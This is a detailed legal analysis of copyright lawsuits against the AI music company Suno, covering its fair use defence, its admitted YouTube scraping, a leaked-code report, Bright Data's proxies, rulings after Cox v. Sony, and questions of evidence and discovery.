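Suno gave its fullest account on August 1, 2024, in its answer to the labels' first lawsuit, in federal court in Massachusetts. Suno (2024) wrote that its tens of millions of training recordings "presumably included" some of the labels' music. It argued that a model has to learn from existing examples to make new music in established genres, and said it had therefore gathered about as many as it could find. It wrote that it had collected them from the open internet while "abiding by paywalls, password protections, and the like", and had collected text descriptions in the same way.

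Suno's legal argument is that training copies are only a step towards something new. Nobody listens to them. The model derives statistical patterns from them, such as how a drumbeat differs between country and hip-hop, and uses the patterns to generate other songs. The labels had said explicitly that they were not suing over those songs. If the finished product is lawful, Suno argued, the private copying needed to make it is fair use, and no American court had ever held otherwise. (No court had yet ruled on fair use in the training of generative AI.)

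Suno's precedents included *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), which allowed a game developer to copy Sega's software to make competing games, and *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), which Suno summarised as permitting a search engine to copy essentially all the images on the open internet and show small versions of them. Both rulings come from the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind the California court hearing Reservoir's case. *Kelly* also helps explain why the wording about paywalls matters to Suno, because its training looks most like image search if it collected only what was open to everyone.

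On the same day, Suno's chief executive made the argument in *The Future of Music* (Shulman, 2024), comparing the model to a child who learns to write rock songs by listening to a lot of rock. He wrote that "learning is not infringing" and that Suno trained on good-quality music from the open internet, just as Google and OpenAI trained their models on the open internet, but he did not mention paywalls.

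Suno wrote its answer in response to record labels, and some of its arguments would not work against a publisher. Suno relied on a rule that lets anyone imitate the sound of a recording as long as they do not copy the recording itself. The rule applies only to sound recordings, and Suno noted that it has "no analog in any other part of copyright law". It therefore does not protect a new song that reproduces the melody of an old one.

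The labels had also shown that Suno could produce something close to "Johnny B. Goode". Suno replied that this did not prove it had copied Universal's version, because hundreds of other recordings of the song exist and the similarities were largely features of the composition, which apparently belonged to two publishers outside the lawsuit. That is a good reply to a label but a poor one to a publisher, because each of those recordings contains the publisher's song.

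### What Suno has admitted about YouTube

The 2024 answer did not name any website, and 404 Media noted at the time that Suno had not explained how it scraped the songs. In May 2025, six months before the hack, Suno told the labels that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with free tools such as YT-DL and YT-DLP, according to a court order described in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*.

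Suno formally made the admission on September 1, 2026, in its answer to the labels' amended complaint. Suno (2026) still described its sources as "publicly available". It also argued that any infringement was innocent, which would let the court award as little as $200 a work. At that rate, damages for Reservoir's 1,050 songs would total $210,000.

The September answer also incorporates the 2024 preliminary statement, which contains the sentence about paywalls. Suno therefore repeated that claim in court almost seven weeks after 404 Media reported on the leaked code.

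Suno sees no conflict between respecting paywalls and downloading from YouTube, because it considers YouTube part of the open internet. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*, Suno's lawyers argued in October 2025 that anyone can freely access YouTube videos and that the law forbids bypassing controls on access but not controls on copying.

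The reported use of Bright Data's proxies on YouTube does not clearly contradict Suno's 2024 answer either, because most videos require no password or payment. In that answer, Suno did not mention limits on downloads, checks for bots or websites' terms of service, unless it meant "and the like" to include them.

Suno's use of particular songs has also come up in a German case that, like Reservoir's, concerns compositions. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and publishers, sued Suno in Munich in January 2025. According to CMS's *GEMA v. Suno*, a law firm's summary of the case, it is undisputed that Suno trained its model on six well-known musical works, and Suno used stream ripping to do so.

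### The statement on the hack

Suno responded to the leak in a statement for 404 Media's July 15, 2026 report. Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code* quotes the statement at length. Suno confirmed the breach and said the code was mostly outdated and "no longer in use at Suno". It added that, as its public filings already stated, it had trained its models on publicly available music files and related metadata from other companies' websites on the open internet.

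The strongest version of this reply is that the leak changed very little, because Suno had told a court two years earlier that it had collected nearly all the music it could find. Code from that period would naturally name music sites and list large numbers of hours of audio.

But calling the code outdated does not answer a lawsuit over past copying. Once a scraper has collected songs, a company can delete the program and keep training on the files for years. Suno may have used the code to build the datasets for its earlier models, even if it no longer used it in 2025. 404 Media dated the code to 2023 and 2024, which fits that explanation.

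The old datasets may also have influenced Suno's current model, v6, which it released on September 9, 2026. When Universal and Sony sued over v6 nine days later, they argued that it had learned from the earlier models and was "the fruit of the same poisoned tree". Suno called the lawsuit fundamentally flawed. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Suno wehrt sich medial gegen neue Klage der Majors*, quotes Suno as saying that v6 learned from licensed music, from users' contributions and preferences, and from what its own team had learned. He takes this as confirmation that Suno trained v6 on the output of older versions. If he is right, the scraped music influenced v6 indirectly, through songs the older models generated.

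In the reported statement, Suno did not deny scraping Deezer, Genius or Pond5, and it did not mention Bright Data. These omissions are weak evidence against Suno, since a company being sued has good reasons to say little, and news outlets may not have printed everything Suno sent them.

A Suno spokesperson said that the company does not use artist names as a category of training metadata, according to Music Business Worldwide. This could be true even if Suno saved two million artist records, as Reservoir alleges, because it may have used them only to find songs.

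### Deezer, Pond5 and the claim about paywalls

The 2024 answer is harder to reconcile with the Deezer and Pond5 datasets, because both services charge for access. A change in Suno's practices would not easily explain the difference, since the answer and the leaked code date from about the same time. Innocent explanations are possible, but Suno has not publicly offered any.

Suno might have collected free previews. If Deezer let any visitor hear 30 seconds of a song, Suno's 12,287 hours would be about 1.47 million previews, a believable number for a large streaming service.

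Short previews cannot explain the Pond5 figure of 62,117 hours. Even if Suno had taken audio from all 2.5 million tracks in Pond5's library, it would have needed an average of 89 seconds from each, about three times the length of a 30-second preview. However, Pond5 might have let customers play whole tracks before buying them, and a scraper could have saved those.

The possible explanations compare with Suno's 2024 answer as follows:

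| Possible explanation | Consistent with "abiding by paywalls, password protections"? |
|---|---|
| Short previews, open to everyone | Yes, but they can explain only Deezer |
| Whole tracks that anyone could play without an account | Yes |
| Free accounts | Doubtful, because music behind a login is not obviously on the "open Internet" |
| Paid accounts | Only in the sense that Suno would have paid, and with the same doubt about the "open Internet" |
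| A collection that someone else had put together | Depends on how that person got the music |
| A way around the login or payment | No |

The length of the files in the Deezer dataset would help narrow this down. Thirty-second clips would support Suno's account, while complete songs would rule out short previews. Suno told the court in 2024 that it had preserved all of its training data, so someone should be able to check.

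Suno's account fits the podcasts in the leaked code better. Engadget notes that Suno apparently found them through RSS feeds, which podcasters publish so that apps can download their episodes.

### The California disclosures

A California law known as AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. For the music models, Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure*, as it stood on December 2, 2026, lists content from Suno's users, information about their activity, "certain other licensed content" and descriptions written by language models. It also lists publicly available instrument samples, but for a model that does not generate music. Suno says it has used more than 100 million music files, some of which may be under copyright, and has been collecting data since 2023. The disclosure does not mention YouTube, paywalls or music from the open internet.

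This cannot be a complete account of how Suno trained its earlier models. Suno released a test version of its music generator in July 2023, more than two years before its licensing deal with Warner, and it has admitted in court that it trained on audio from YouTube. The page probably describes only v6 and related models. Suno had announced in August 2026 that it would retire all its older models when the new ones arrived. But Suno does not say on the page that it covers only new models, and a reader unfamiliar with the lawsuits could easily conclude that the company had always used licensed music and its users' own material.

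The figure of 100 million files is also weak evidence of how much Suno scraped. At 7 million tracks a day, Suno's users would produce that many in about two weeks.

Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure (Text to Speech)*, which covers speech models such as Bark, makes a much more specific promise. It says that the company trained these models on public audio from the open internet, respected all paywalls and passwords, and does not create login credentials to get training data from websites that require them. If Suno said the same about music, it would directly deny one way it could have got past Deezer's login. That denial still would not cover accounts that Suno already had or data that it bought from a supplier.

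Suno may once have described its music models in the same way, though this is only a guess from the wording of its July statement on the hack. The statement uses almost the same words as the speech document, with "music files" in place of "audio files", and says that Suno had already given this description in its "disclosures".

### Suno's response to Reservoir

News searches on December 6, 2026, turned up no answer from Suno to Reservoir's complaint, no motion to dismiss and no request to move the case to Massachusetts. Suno may have filed something that no news outlet covered. A lack of response by that date would not be unusual, because a defendant that agrees to skip formal delivery of the lawsuit gets 60 days to respond, which would end on December 20 if counted from October 21.

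No Suno filing turned up in the Round Hill and Gerencia cases either. PayAuthors notes that both are before Judge Rita Lin. Those lawsuits began in August, so Suno is more likely to have responded in them already, unless it got extra time.

Suno may well try to move Reservoir's case. When a group of musicians filed a proposed class action in Illinois, Suno (2026) asked the court on January 13 to dismiss it for lack of jurisdiction and improper venue, or else to transfer it. Suno has not contested venue or the court's jurisdiction over it in Massachusetts, where it has its headquarters. The labels' first case there is also far ahead of Reservoir's. Both sides in the labels' case were due to finish exchanging evidence on September 30, and Music Business Worldwide reported that both expected to ask the judge to decide fair use without a trial.

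If Reservoir's case goes ahead, Suno will have to answer the allegations about Bright Data one by one, though a motion to dismiss would delay this. Under federal rules, it can admit an allegation, deny it or say that it lacks the knowledge to do either. Suno has often given the last answer in the labels' cases, for example on who owns the recordings and what YouTube intended its technology to do. It would be much harder for Suno to say that it does not know whether it bought proxies from Bright Data.

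## Bright Data's response and its removal from two earlier lawsuits

Bright Data should also know what Suno bought, but has said even less about it than Suno has. Its only public comment on the music lawsuits appears to be a three-sentence statement. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Bright Data sued again by ‘Blurred Lines’ lawyer Richard Busch*, Bright Data issued it in August 2026 after Round Hill Music sued and repeated it word for word after Gerencia 360 Music sued. The company said it was reviewing the lawsuit and that it provides access to publicly available information on the open internet, and it called access to public web data "legally recognized and well established".

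Bright Data did not confirm or deny that Suno was a customer. Its only response to the allegation that its tools got past logins and paywalls was to describe the information as public. It is not a defendant in Reservoir's lawsuit and does not appear to have commented publicly on it.

### The Meta and X rulings

Bright Data can support its claim about public data by citing two 2024 rulings from the federal court where Reservoir is suing.

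Meta had sued Bright Data over data that Facebook and Instagram users had made public. On January 23, 2024, Judge Edward Chen ruled that Bright Data had not broken Meta's terms of service, because it had collected the data without logging in. Bright Data welcomed the ruling, quoting the judge's reasoning that the terms did not bar "logged-off scraping of public data" and therefore did not bar selling that data. Meta had argued that Bright Data also scraped while logged in, but Courthouse News reports that the judge found too little evidence for that.

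Judge Chen decided the contract claim at summary judgment, where a court considers evidence as well as allegations. The ruling covered only that claim, and MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scraping Public Data* notes that Meta could still amend its allegations and pursue a separate claim of interference with contracts.

The X ruling helps Bright Data more because it deals with proxies. X Corp., which runs the social network X (formerly Twitter), accused Bright Data of scraping its site and selling tools that let others do so. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed all of X's claims in his *Order Dismissing Complaint* of May 9, 2024. He stressed that the case concerned only posts that people could see without an account. In his view, X's limits on how many posts each visitor could view and its use of CAPTCHAs to stop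 bots did not make those posts less public.

X had also argued that proxies deceived it by hiding who was visiting. Judge Alsup replied that anyone's internet address changes when they switch from a home connection to a phone network, and that nobody has a general duty to identify themselves by a particular address.

These findings give Bright Data a good argument about YouTube. Most YouTube videos are as public as those posts, and a limit on requests from one IP address is the same sort of barrier that X used. Bright Data could say that its proxies only helped Suno reach public pages faster, and that it sold Suno the same service it sells to any other business.

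X's remaining claims concerned the copying and selling of posts. X did not own the copyright in what its users wrote, but it tried to control copying through its terms of service. Judge Alsup held that federal copyright law overrode these claims. He said X would otherwise have given itself "de facto copyright ownership" of material that Congress had chosen not to protect, according to Courthouse News.

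The November ruling was less favorable to Bright Data than the one in May. Alsup (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, let X bring back most of its claims about access after X added much more detail. X alleged that scrapers used fake accounts to reach posts reserved for logged-in users, and that Bright Data returned under new addresses after X blocked it. It also alleged that scraping forced it to spend over $100 million a year on extra server capacity.

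| Type of claim | May 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Improper access to X's servers | Dismissed, because X had not properly alleged damage or deception | Mostly allowed to proceed |
| Copying and selling posts | Dismissed, because copyright law overrode the claims | Still barred |
| Circumvention (section 1201) and computer fraud | Not yet in the case | Added, with Bright Data's objections left for later |

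Alsup warned that X's theories of deception might not "bear out in the end", so the November order is not a finding that Bright Data did anything wrong. But the order makes the May ruling a weaker defence of proxies. Changing IP addresses is not deceptive in itself, but it may be if a scraper does it to get back into a site that has blocked the scraper.

### Public facts and playable songs

Gerencia 360 Music answered both rulings in its complaint, arguing that collecting public, uncopyrighted information is "vastly different" from making millions of unlicensed copies of songs and lyrics. An account's follower count is a fact that anyone may record, but a song remains protected even if its publisher lets YouTube play it to everyone for free.

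This is a good reply, though it slightly misdescribes the X case. The posts on X included text, photos and videos, many of them copyrighted, but X had difficulty because other people owned the copyrights.

Alsup illustrated this in November with the example of a historian whose book contains facts, quotations from other people and the historian's own words. If a second historian copies only the facts and quotations, the first cannot stop it, but the people quoted might own rights in their words. Reservoir, Round Hill and Gerencia are like the people quoted, because they say they own or control the copyrights in the songs they are suing over.

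The X ruling even helps the publishers on this point, because they sued for copyright infringement. Law360's *Data Scraper Prevails In Spat With X Corp., Judge Finds Copyright Preemption* (2024) quotes Judge Alsup's conclusion that the copying of public data from social media "should generally be governed by the Copyright Act". Skadden (2024), a law firm, likewise reads the decision as a preference for settling scraping disputes through copyright law.

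Bright Data's statement is an incomplete answer because a right to visit a public page does not include a right to copy everything on it. But if Suno did the copying, the publishers also needed a reason to hold Bright Data responsible for it.

### The Round Hill and Gerencia claims

Round Hill sued Suno and Bright Data on August 17, 2026, and Gerencia sued them on August 31. These were the first two AI copyright lawsuits against Bright Data, according to *Suno sued again. This time by Gerencia 360 Music*, an entry on the case-tracking site ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Round Hill, whose catalogue includes "Iris" and "Total Eclipse of the Heart", initially listed 500 compositions and planned to add thousands more. Gerencia, which specialises in Regional Mexican music, sued over both compositions and sound recordings.

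Both accused Bright Data of contributory infringement, which means being legally responsible for someone else's infringement because of the help one gave. They calculated the damages by multiplying the $150,000 maximum by the number of works:

- Round Hill: 500 × $150,000 = $75 million
- Gerencia: 444 × $150,000 = $66.6 million

Gerencia sought another $66.6 million from Suno for the same 444 works. It probably could not have collected both amounts, because the Copyright Act provides one award of statutory damages per work when two defendants are jointly liable. Suing Bright Data would mainly have given Gerencia a second company to collect from.

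Gerencia left open whether Suno or Bright Data had run the scraper. If Bright Data had, it would have made copies too, and Gerencia could have accused it of direct infringement. Gerencia accused only Suno of this, which suggests its lawyers had little evidence that Bright Data ran the scraper.

Gerencia also offered little evidence of what Bright Data knew. It cited no contract, email or invoice. It inferred from Bright Data's business with AI companies, and from the publicity about AI training since 2023, that the company must have known about the infringement.

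### Contributory infringement after *Cox v. Sony*

Gerencia relied on a test that courts in California had used for years. Under that test, a company was liable if it knew of someone else's infringement and either materially contributed to it or failed to take simple steps to stop it. Publicity about AI training and a large sale of proxies might together have been enough for such a claim to survive a motion to dismiss.

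The Supreme Court had already made the test much stricter in March 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, because it kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were pirating songs. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is not liable merely because it knows that some customers will use its service to infringe. The provider must intend its service to be used for infringement, and a plaintiff can prove that intent in only two ways.

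One is to show that the provider induced the infringement, for example by advertising its service as a way to get pirated music. The other is to show that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Gerencia's complaint does not mention *Cox*, although the Supreme Court had decided it five months earlier. The lawyers supported the older test with a ruling from October 2025, before *Cox*, in a case against Anthropic.

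Round Hill and Gerencia both made one allegation that fits the new test. They alleged that the services Bright Data gave Suno were "only good for copyright infringement", which, if true, would mean the services were tailored to infringement. But proxies and scraping tools have lawful uses too. A proxy that helps download songs could also help a scraper like the one Judge Alsup gave as an example in the X case, which collects inmates' court dates from a county jail's website to help journalists.

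404 Media did not report that Bright Data had built anything specially for Suno, such as a scraper for music sites or a dataset of commercial songs. Such a product would make the allegation more believable.

Inducement is also hard to prove from the evidence in the complaint. Bright Data's "zero blocks" slogan encourages customers to get around blocks, and its advertisement for audio tracks encourages them to train AI on audio. Neither encourages them to copy songs without permission, though a message from a Bright Data salesperson who knew what Suno wanted might.

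Bright Data could also have relied on any successful defence by Suno. If a court decided that Suno's copying was fair use, there would be no infringement for Bright Data to have contributed to.

*Cox* therefore seriously weakened the contributory claims. Gerencia had also accused Bright Data of selling tools designed to bypass access controls, bypassing them itself and removing credits from songs. Those claims rest on the DMCA, and *Cox* did not affect them in the same way. Gerencia sought the maximum for them, $32.3 million, from Suno and Bright Data together.

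### The October 19 notices

On October 19, 2026, Round Hill and Gerencia both dropped Bright Data from their lawsuits. Each filed a one-page notice that gave no reason and did not mention a settlement, according to PayAuthors. Ten days earlier, the court had formally designated the two cases as related. Reservoir, represented by the same lawyers, sued on October 21 and named only Suno as a defendant.

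Round Hill and Gerencia used a rule that lets a plaintiff drop a defendant without the judge's approval if the defendant has not filed an answer or a motion for summary judgment. Bright Data had presumably filed neither.

The plaintiffs dropped the claims "without prejudice", so they could sue Bright Data again. If they did and then dropped the same claim by notice a second time, that would normally count as losing it. Copyright claims generally expire after three years, which California's federal courts usually count from when the owner discovered the infringement or should have. Gerencia says Bright Data's role became public on July 15, 2026. If a court accepted that date, Gerencia would have until about July 2029 to sue.

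Any explanation for the notices is conjecture. *Cox* is an obvious possible reason, but the lawyers could have dropped only the contributory claims and kept the DMCA ones. They also sued five months after the Supreme Court decided *Cox*, so the ruling would explain the change only if they had overlooked it or had since come to see it as a bigger problem.

Another possibility is that Bright Data agreed to provide records or testimony about Suno. Plaintiffs sometimes release a supplier in exchange for help against its customer, and the notices would not have to mention such a deal. No public evidence of one has emerged, though. Bright Data may also have paid the plaintiffs, but Round Hill had said it intended to take its case to trial.

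The most likely explanation is probably that the lawyers decided Bright Data was not worth the delay, since Suno can be liable for the same damages. Bright Data has shown in the Meta and X cases that it will defend its business in court at length. Keeping it as a defendant would have meant arguing about proxies, *Cox* and public data before reaching Suno's use of the songs. The timing fits this explanation, since the lawyers removed Bright Data from both existing cases on the same day and left it out of the next one.

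### How Reservoir can get Bright Data's records

Evidence from Bright Data is harder to obtain because the company is not a defendant. If it were, Reservoir could send it written questions and ask it to admit or deny specific facts, such as whether Suno had an account in 2023. Reservoir instead needs a subpoena, which can require documents and testimony but not answers to written questions. Bright Data could object that the request was too broad or too costly.

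The parent company, Bright Data Ltd., is in Netanya, Israel, but its American subsidiary, Bright Data, Inc., has offices in New York and San Francisco, so Reservoir can subpoena the subsidiary more easily. If only the parent has the relevant records, Reservoir may need help from an Israeli court.

Bright Data also protects its customers' names. At a hearing in the X case, it acknowledged that it had handed over customer information in another lawsuit with the identifying details removed. Anonymous records would be nearly useless to Reservoir, which has to connect particular purchases and traffic to Suno. A judge could order Bright Data to name Suno and protect privacy by keeping the records confidential.

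Reservoir can avoid some of these problems by asking Suno for its invoices, account settings and scraping logs. If Suno no longer has its logs from 2023 and 2024, Bright Data may be the only other source, and it may not have kept them either.

Leaving out Bright Data also creates a risk for Reservoir if Suno did not run the scraper itself. Gerencia at first named both companies as defendants, but Reservoir sued only Suno. If the records showed that Bright Data had bypassed a login and delivered finished files, Suno could argue that it had not bypassed anything. Reservoir would then have to prove that Suno was responsible for Bright Data's actions.

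### Bright Data and jurisdiction over Suno

Gerencia had also cited Bright Data in arguing that a California court could hear its case against Suno. A California court can normally hear a claim against an out-of-state company only if the claim arises from or relates to something the company did in California or directed at it.

Gerencia listed several connections between Suno and northern California, but some are only weakly related to the alleged copying. Suno opened its San Francisco office in March 2026, two or three years after its programmers apparently wrote the leaked code. Suno trained models on Oracle's servers, some of which are in San Jose, but Gerencia also listed servers in Virginia, Illinois and Arizona. Suno's Californian customers and investors are not evidence of where any copying took place.

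Gerencia therefore added that Bright Data was Suno's "agent" and that Bright Data's connections with California should count as Suno's. The court in X's lawsuit had already found that Bright Data had enough connections with the state for the case to proceed there. Bright Data had directed customers to a sales office in San Francisco, had many sales staff in the Bay Area and sold proxies with Californian addresses.

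This argument was weak even while Bright Data was a defendant. An agent acts on another company's behalf and under its control, and a business that rents out proxies is ordinarily just a supplier. The argument would be stronger if Bright Data had scraped songs on Suno's instructions. In addition, the X ruling concerned Bright Data's dealings with X, then based in San Francisco, and did not establish that Bright Data had served Suno from California.

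Reservoir could still make the same argument, because an agent does not have to be a defendant. It may have a better argument based on YouTube's location, since YouTube has its headquarters in San Bruno, within the court's district. Reservoir does not need the Bright Data evidence to prove the YouTube downloads, because Suno has admitted them.

Bright Data's absence could nevertheless make it easier for Suno to move the case to Massachusetts. Unless all parties agree, a federal court can generally transfer a case only to a place where the plaintiff could have sued every defendant. Suno can be sued in Massachusetts because its headquarters are there, but Bright Data might have disputed that it could be.

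## Whether the code can prove that Reservoir's songs were copied

Whichever court hears the case, Reservoir will eventually have to prove copying one song at a time. Suno argued in its *Opposition to Plaintiffs' Second Motion for Leave to Amend Complaint* (2026), filed in the labels' case in June, that copyright claims are "work-specific". A plaintiff has to show that it owns each work and that the defendant copied it. The leaked code is badly suited to this because 404 Media did not report any list of songs in it.

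The totals would hardly change if Suno had skipped Reservoir's songs. One recording of each of the 1,050 songs, at the average length in the youtube_music dataset, comes to about 59 hours, or 0.05% of that dataset. The two million artist records that Reservoir mentions are also weak evidence of copying. An entry for Johnny Cash would show that Suno had his name on a list, but not which of his songs, if any, it downloaded.

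### What Reservoir would have to show for "Ring of Fire"

To connect "Ring of Fire" fully to Suno's product, Reservoir would need three facts, though not every claim depends on all of them:

| Fact | Where it matters | What the reported code shows |
|---|---|---|
| Suno had a recording of the song, or its lyrics, in a dataset | All three counts | Names and sizes of datasets, but no titles |
| Where Suno got that file, and how | Circumvention and removal of credits | Proxies for YouTube, nothing clear for other sites |
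| Suno used the file to train a model that it released | Fair use, and the request to destroy model weights | No reported link between a song and a model |

The first fact should be the easiest to establish, because any recording of the song or a page of its lyrics would be enough. For "Ring of Fire", the recordings include Cash's, Anita Carter's earlier version, and later covers by the Animals and Social Distortion.

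The second fact matters less for the copying claim. If a Suno employee had copied the song from a CD, Reservoir could still sue over the copy but could not allege that Suno had bypassed YouTube's rolling cipher or Deezer's login to get it.

The third fact is harder to prove because a developer does not necessarily train on everything it downloads. According to UMG Recordings' *[Proposed] Second Amended Complaint* (2026), which the labels wrote after inspecting Suno's data, Suno copied huge numbers of recordings, removed duplicates, poor-quality files and other unwanted material, then converted the rest into a form its models could use and trained them on it. Suno might therefore have stored a muffled bootleg of "Ring of Fire" without ever training a model on it.

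Downloading the bootleg would still have made a copy, so Reservoir could win on the first count without proving that Suno trained on it. It would need that proof to argue that the song is in the model's weights. Suno has also released many versions of its model, and Reservoir would have to connect the song to a particular one. v6 may be connected to it only through songs that older models generated.

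### Why Suno's admission may be enough for now

Reservoir does not have to prove any of this yet. If Suno asks the judge to dismiss the copying claim, the judge will decide whether the claim is plausible. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the facts Reservoir alleges must support a reasonable inference that Suno is liable.

Suno's admission that it trained on essentially all good-quality music on the open internet probably supports the inference that it copied Reservoir's songs by itself. "Ring of Fire" is easy to find on YouTube, and Suno admits downloading from there. The copying claim would be almost as strong if the judge ignored every paragraph about the hack.

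In the labels' case, Suno came close to conceding this point in its June brief, because the labels' catalogues are so large. Reservoir's catalogue is much smaller, so its size alone is weaker evidence of copying. By trial, Reservoir would need better evidence for its more obscure songs.

Reservoir could also look for evidence in the songs Suno generates. UMG Recordings' *First Amended Complaint* (2026) describes how the labels wrote prompts aimed at particular recordings and got music they considered a close match. Crowell & Moring's *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits* gives an example in which the labels asked for 1950s rock and roll with an energetic male singer and supplied Chuck Berry's lyrics.

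This method suits a publisher. Lyrics do not contain a melody, so if Suno returned the tune of "Ring of Fire" when given only the words, the obvious explanation would be that it had learned the tune from a recording. A court in Munich has already accepted a related argument about compositions. It found on July 31, 2026, according to CMS's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Case Tracker*, that Suno infringed copyright by storing protected songs in its model and giving them to users in its outputs. The judgment is not final.

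A failed test would prove little, because a model can learn from a song without being able to reproduce it. Testing also requires access to the right model. Suno has announced the retirement of its older models, so Reservoir might have to ask the court for access to them.

### Audio fingerprinting in the labels' case

Universal and Sony now have much better evidence than the code or the outputs, because they have examined the training data using Audible Magic, a service that identifies recordings by their audio fingerprints.

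A fingerprint is a compact numerical summary of how a recording sounds, based on features such as which frequencies are strong at each moment. The software compares it with a database of fingerprints from known recordings. Because the software works from the sound, it could recognise Cash's "Ring of Fire" even if Suno had stored the song under a meaningless file name and removed the artist and title.

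According to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add over 61k recordings to Suno lawsuit*, the labels' experts first made a fingerprint of every audio file in Suno's training data. This took two full weeks in a secure room at the office of Suno's lawyers. They then sent the fingerprints to Audible Magic, which searched its database for matches. The audio did not have to leave Suno's control.

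Most of the delay came from negotiation. Suno sent a first draft of the inspection rules on January 19, 2025, and the labels received the final matches on January 15, 2026, almost a year later. The inspection and matching took only about two months. Each side blamed the other for the rest. Suno said the labels had proposed an intrusive procedure and wanted to find out how much of the data belonged to their competitors. The labels said Suno had agreed to the first stage and then withdrawn its consent.

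The hacker broke into Suno three weeks after the inspection began. The labels had their matches six months before 404 Media published its article.

The labels say they found millions of their recordings and chose 61,026 of them for the lawsuit. The matches did not prove that the labels owned the copyrights, because a match only shows who submitted a recording to Audible Magic's database. To check ownership, Sony compared the matches with copyright registrations and the standard code numbers that identify recordings. Universal used lists from its earlier lawsuits and consulted artists' representatives.

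Reservoir would have to adapt the method because it is suing over compositions. A fingerprint of Cash's recording will find copies of that recording, but it will normally miss Social Distortion's cover, which sounds different. Reservoir would need a list of the known recordings of each song, and would probably still miss an amateur cover that is not in the database. Lyrics would be easier to find if Suno kept the text it collected from Genius, because Reservoir could search for a distinctive line.

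### The 61,026 recordings and the second lawsuit

On May 21, 2026, the labels asked to add the 61,026 recordings to the 560 in their original lawsuit. Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused on August 18. Music Business Worldwide reports that he wrote that "the magnitude of the alleged infringement is not a defense" but that adding so many works would complicate and delay the case. He thought a fair use ruling would probably settle the main issue and that Suno was entitled to a timely one.

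The reported reasons for the refusal concern timing, not the reliability of fingerprinting. Judge Saylor said the labels could sue over the other recordings separately, and they did on September 18. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) puts the new list at 60,202 recordings, 824 fewer than the labels had tried to add. Judge Saylor has this case as well.

Other judges have refused to let music companies expand their AI cases late. In June 2026, a New York judge stopped Sony from adding 30,442 recordings to its lawsuit against Udio, another AI music generator, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*. The most relevant ruling for Reservoir is from its own court. Suno's brief cites that October 2025 ruling, which stopped music publishers from adding works to their case against Anthropic because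 they had not been diligent in identifying them.

These rulings favour Reservoir's decision to list 1,050 songs at the start. Round Hill's plan to add thousands of songs later is riskier. If it waits for fingerprinting results before adding the songs, a judge may tell it to file another lawsuit.

The labels' second lawsuit could help Reservoir directly. Sony owns Cash's famous recording of "Ring of Fire" and Miles Davis's recording of "So What", and Reservoir claims both compositions. If either is among the 60,202 recordings on the labels' list, the labels have in effect alleged that they found Reservoir's song in Suno's training data, and Reservoir could ask for the match. A recording's absence from the list would mean little, because the labels included only a small fraction of what they found. The list is also unlikely to help with Madonna's or Joni Mitchell's best-known recordings, because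 Warner owns them and the labels' results covered only Universal and Sony.

### Using the 404 Media article in court

A complaint does not have to contain evidence that a jury could hear. Lawyers can base an allegation on a news report if they have made reasonable inquiries and expect to find evidence for it. The hacked code can therefore help Reservoir survive a motion to dismiss, even if the jury never hears about the news report.

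Suno has recently lost two arguments at this stage. Judge Saylor allowed the labels to bring their claim about YouTube's rolling cipher, and the court then applied the same reasoning in country musician Tony Justice's lawsuit. Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026) explains that the court found the allegations plausible and refused to dismiss the claim. Both cases concerned YouTube. Reservoir's allegation that Suno got past logins on Deezer and Genius has less factual support, so it is more likely to be dismissed.

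At trial, the article would be nearly useless as proof of what the code contains. Suppose Reservoir wanted to prove that Suno had 12,287 hours of audio from Deezer. A programmer apparently wrote that number in a comment, and a reporter repeated it in the article. Both statements were made outside court, and the rule against hearsay generally stops a party from using such statements to prove that they are true. Reservoir would need a separate legal ground for admitting each one.

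Reservoir has a good argument for using the programmer's comment as evidence. A party can use its opponent's own statements, including what the opponent's employees said about their work while they worked there. Reservoir would have to show that a Suno employee wrote the comment, which the code's version history should reveal. This rule does not cover the article, because the reporter did not work for Suno, so Reservoir needs the file itself.

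Some of the file may not be hearsay. An instruction to send a download through a proxy is a command to a computer and does not assert a fact. A number that software produces automatically is not a person's statement. In 2015, the Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning to a marker that Google Earth had placed on a map automatically. The count of 2,013,545 clips might not be hearsay for the same reason if a program kept it up to date.

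Reservoir would also have to authenticate the file by offering enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, which is a fairly low bar. Suno's confirmation of the breach, which Engadget reported, and its description of the code as mostly outdated both help. However, Suno has not publicly vouched for each file, and the anonymous hacker could have changed a number or a comment. A Suno engineer could settle the matter by comparing the hacker's copy with the original.

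Another rule generally requires a party to prove a document's contents with the original or a reliable copy, and a journalist's description is neither. An exception applies when the opponent has the original and fails to produce it after proper notice, so Suno could not withhold the file and still rely on this rule.

### Documents stolen by somebody else

The theft does not automatically make the code unusable. Federal courts admit relevant evidence unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule excludes it, and no general rule excludes stolen documents from a civil case. The ban on illegally seized evidence in criminal trials is meant to restrain the government.

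In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), representatives of McDowell's former employer had forced open his desk and safes and given some of his private papers to the Justice Department. The Supreme Court let the department use the papers because no government official had taken part in the theft. The decision concerned a criminal investigation, so it does not settle what happens in a copyright lawsuit, but it supports an innocent recipient's use of stolen papers.

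A more recent ruling favours Suno. In 2016, a federal judge in Missouri stopped customers who were suing the dating site Ashley Madison from using leaked internal emails in their complaint. The emails included messages between the company and its lawyers, which are normally privileged. But the judge also objected more broadly to letting the customers benefit from a hack by using documents obtained outside the normal court process.

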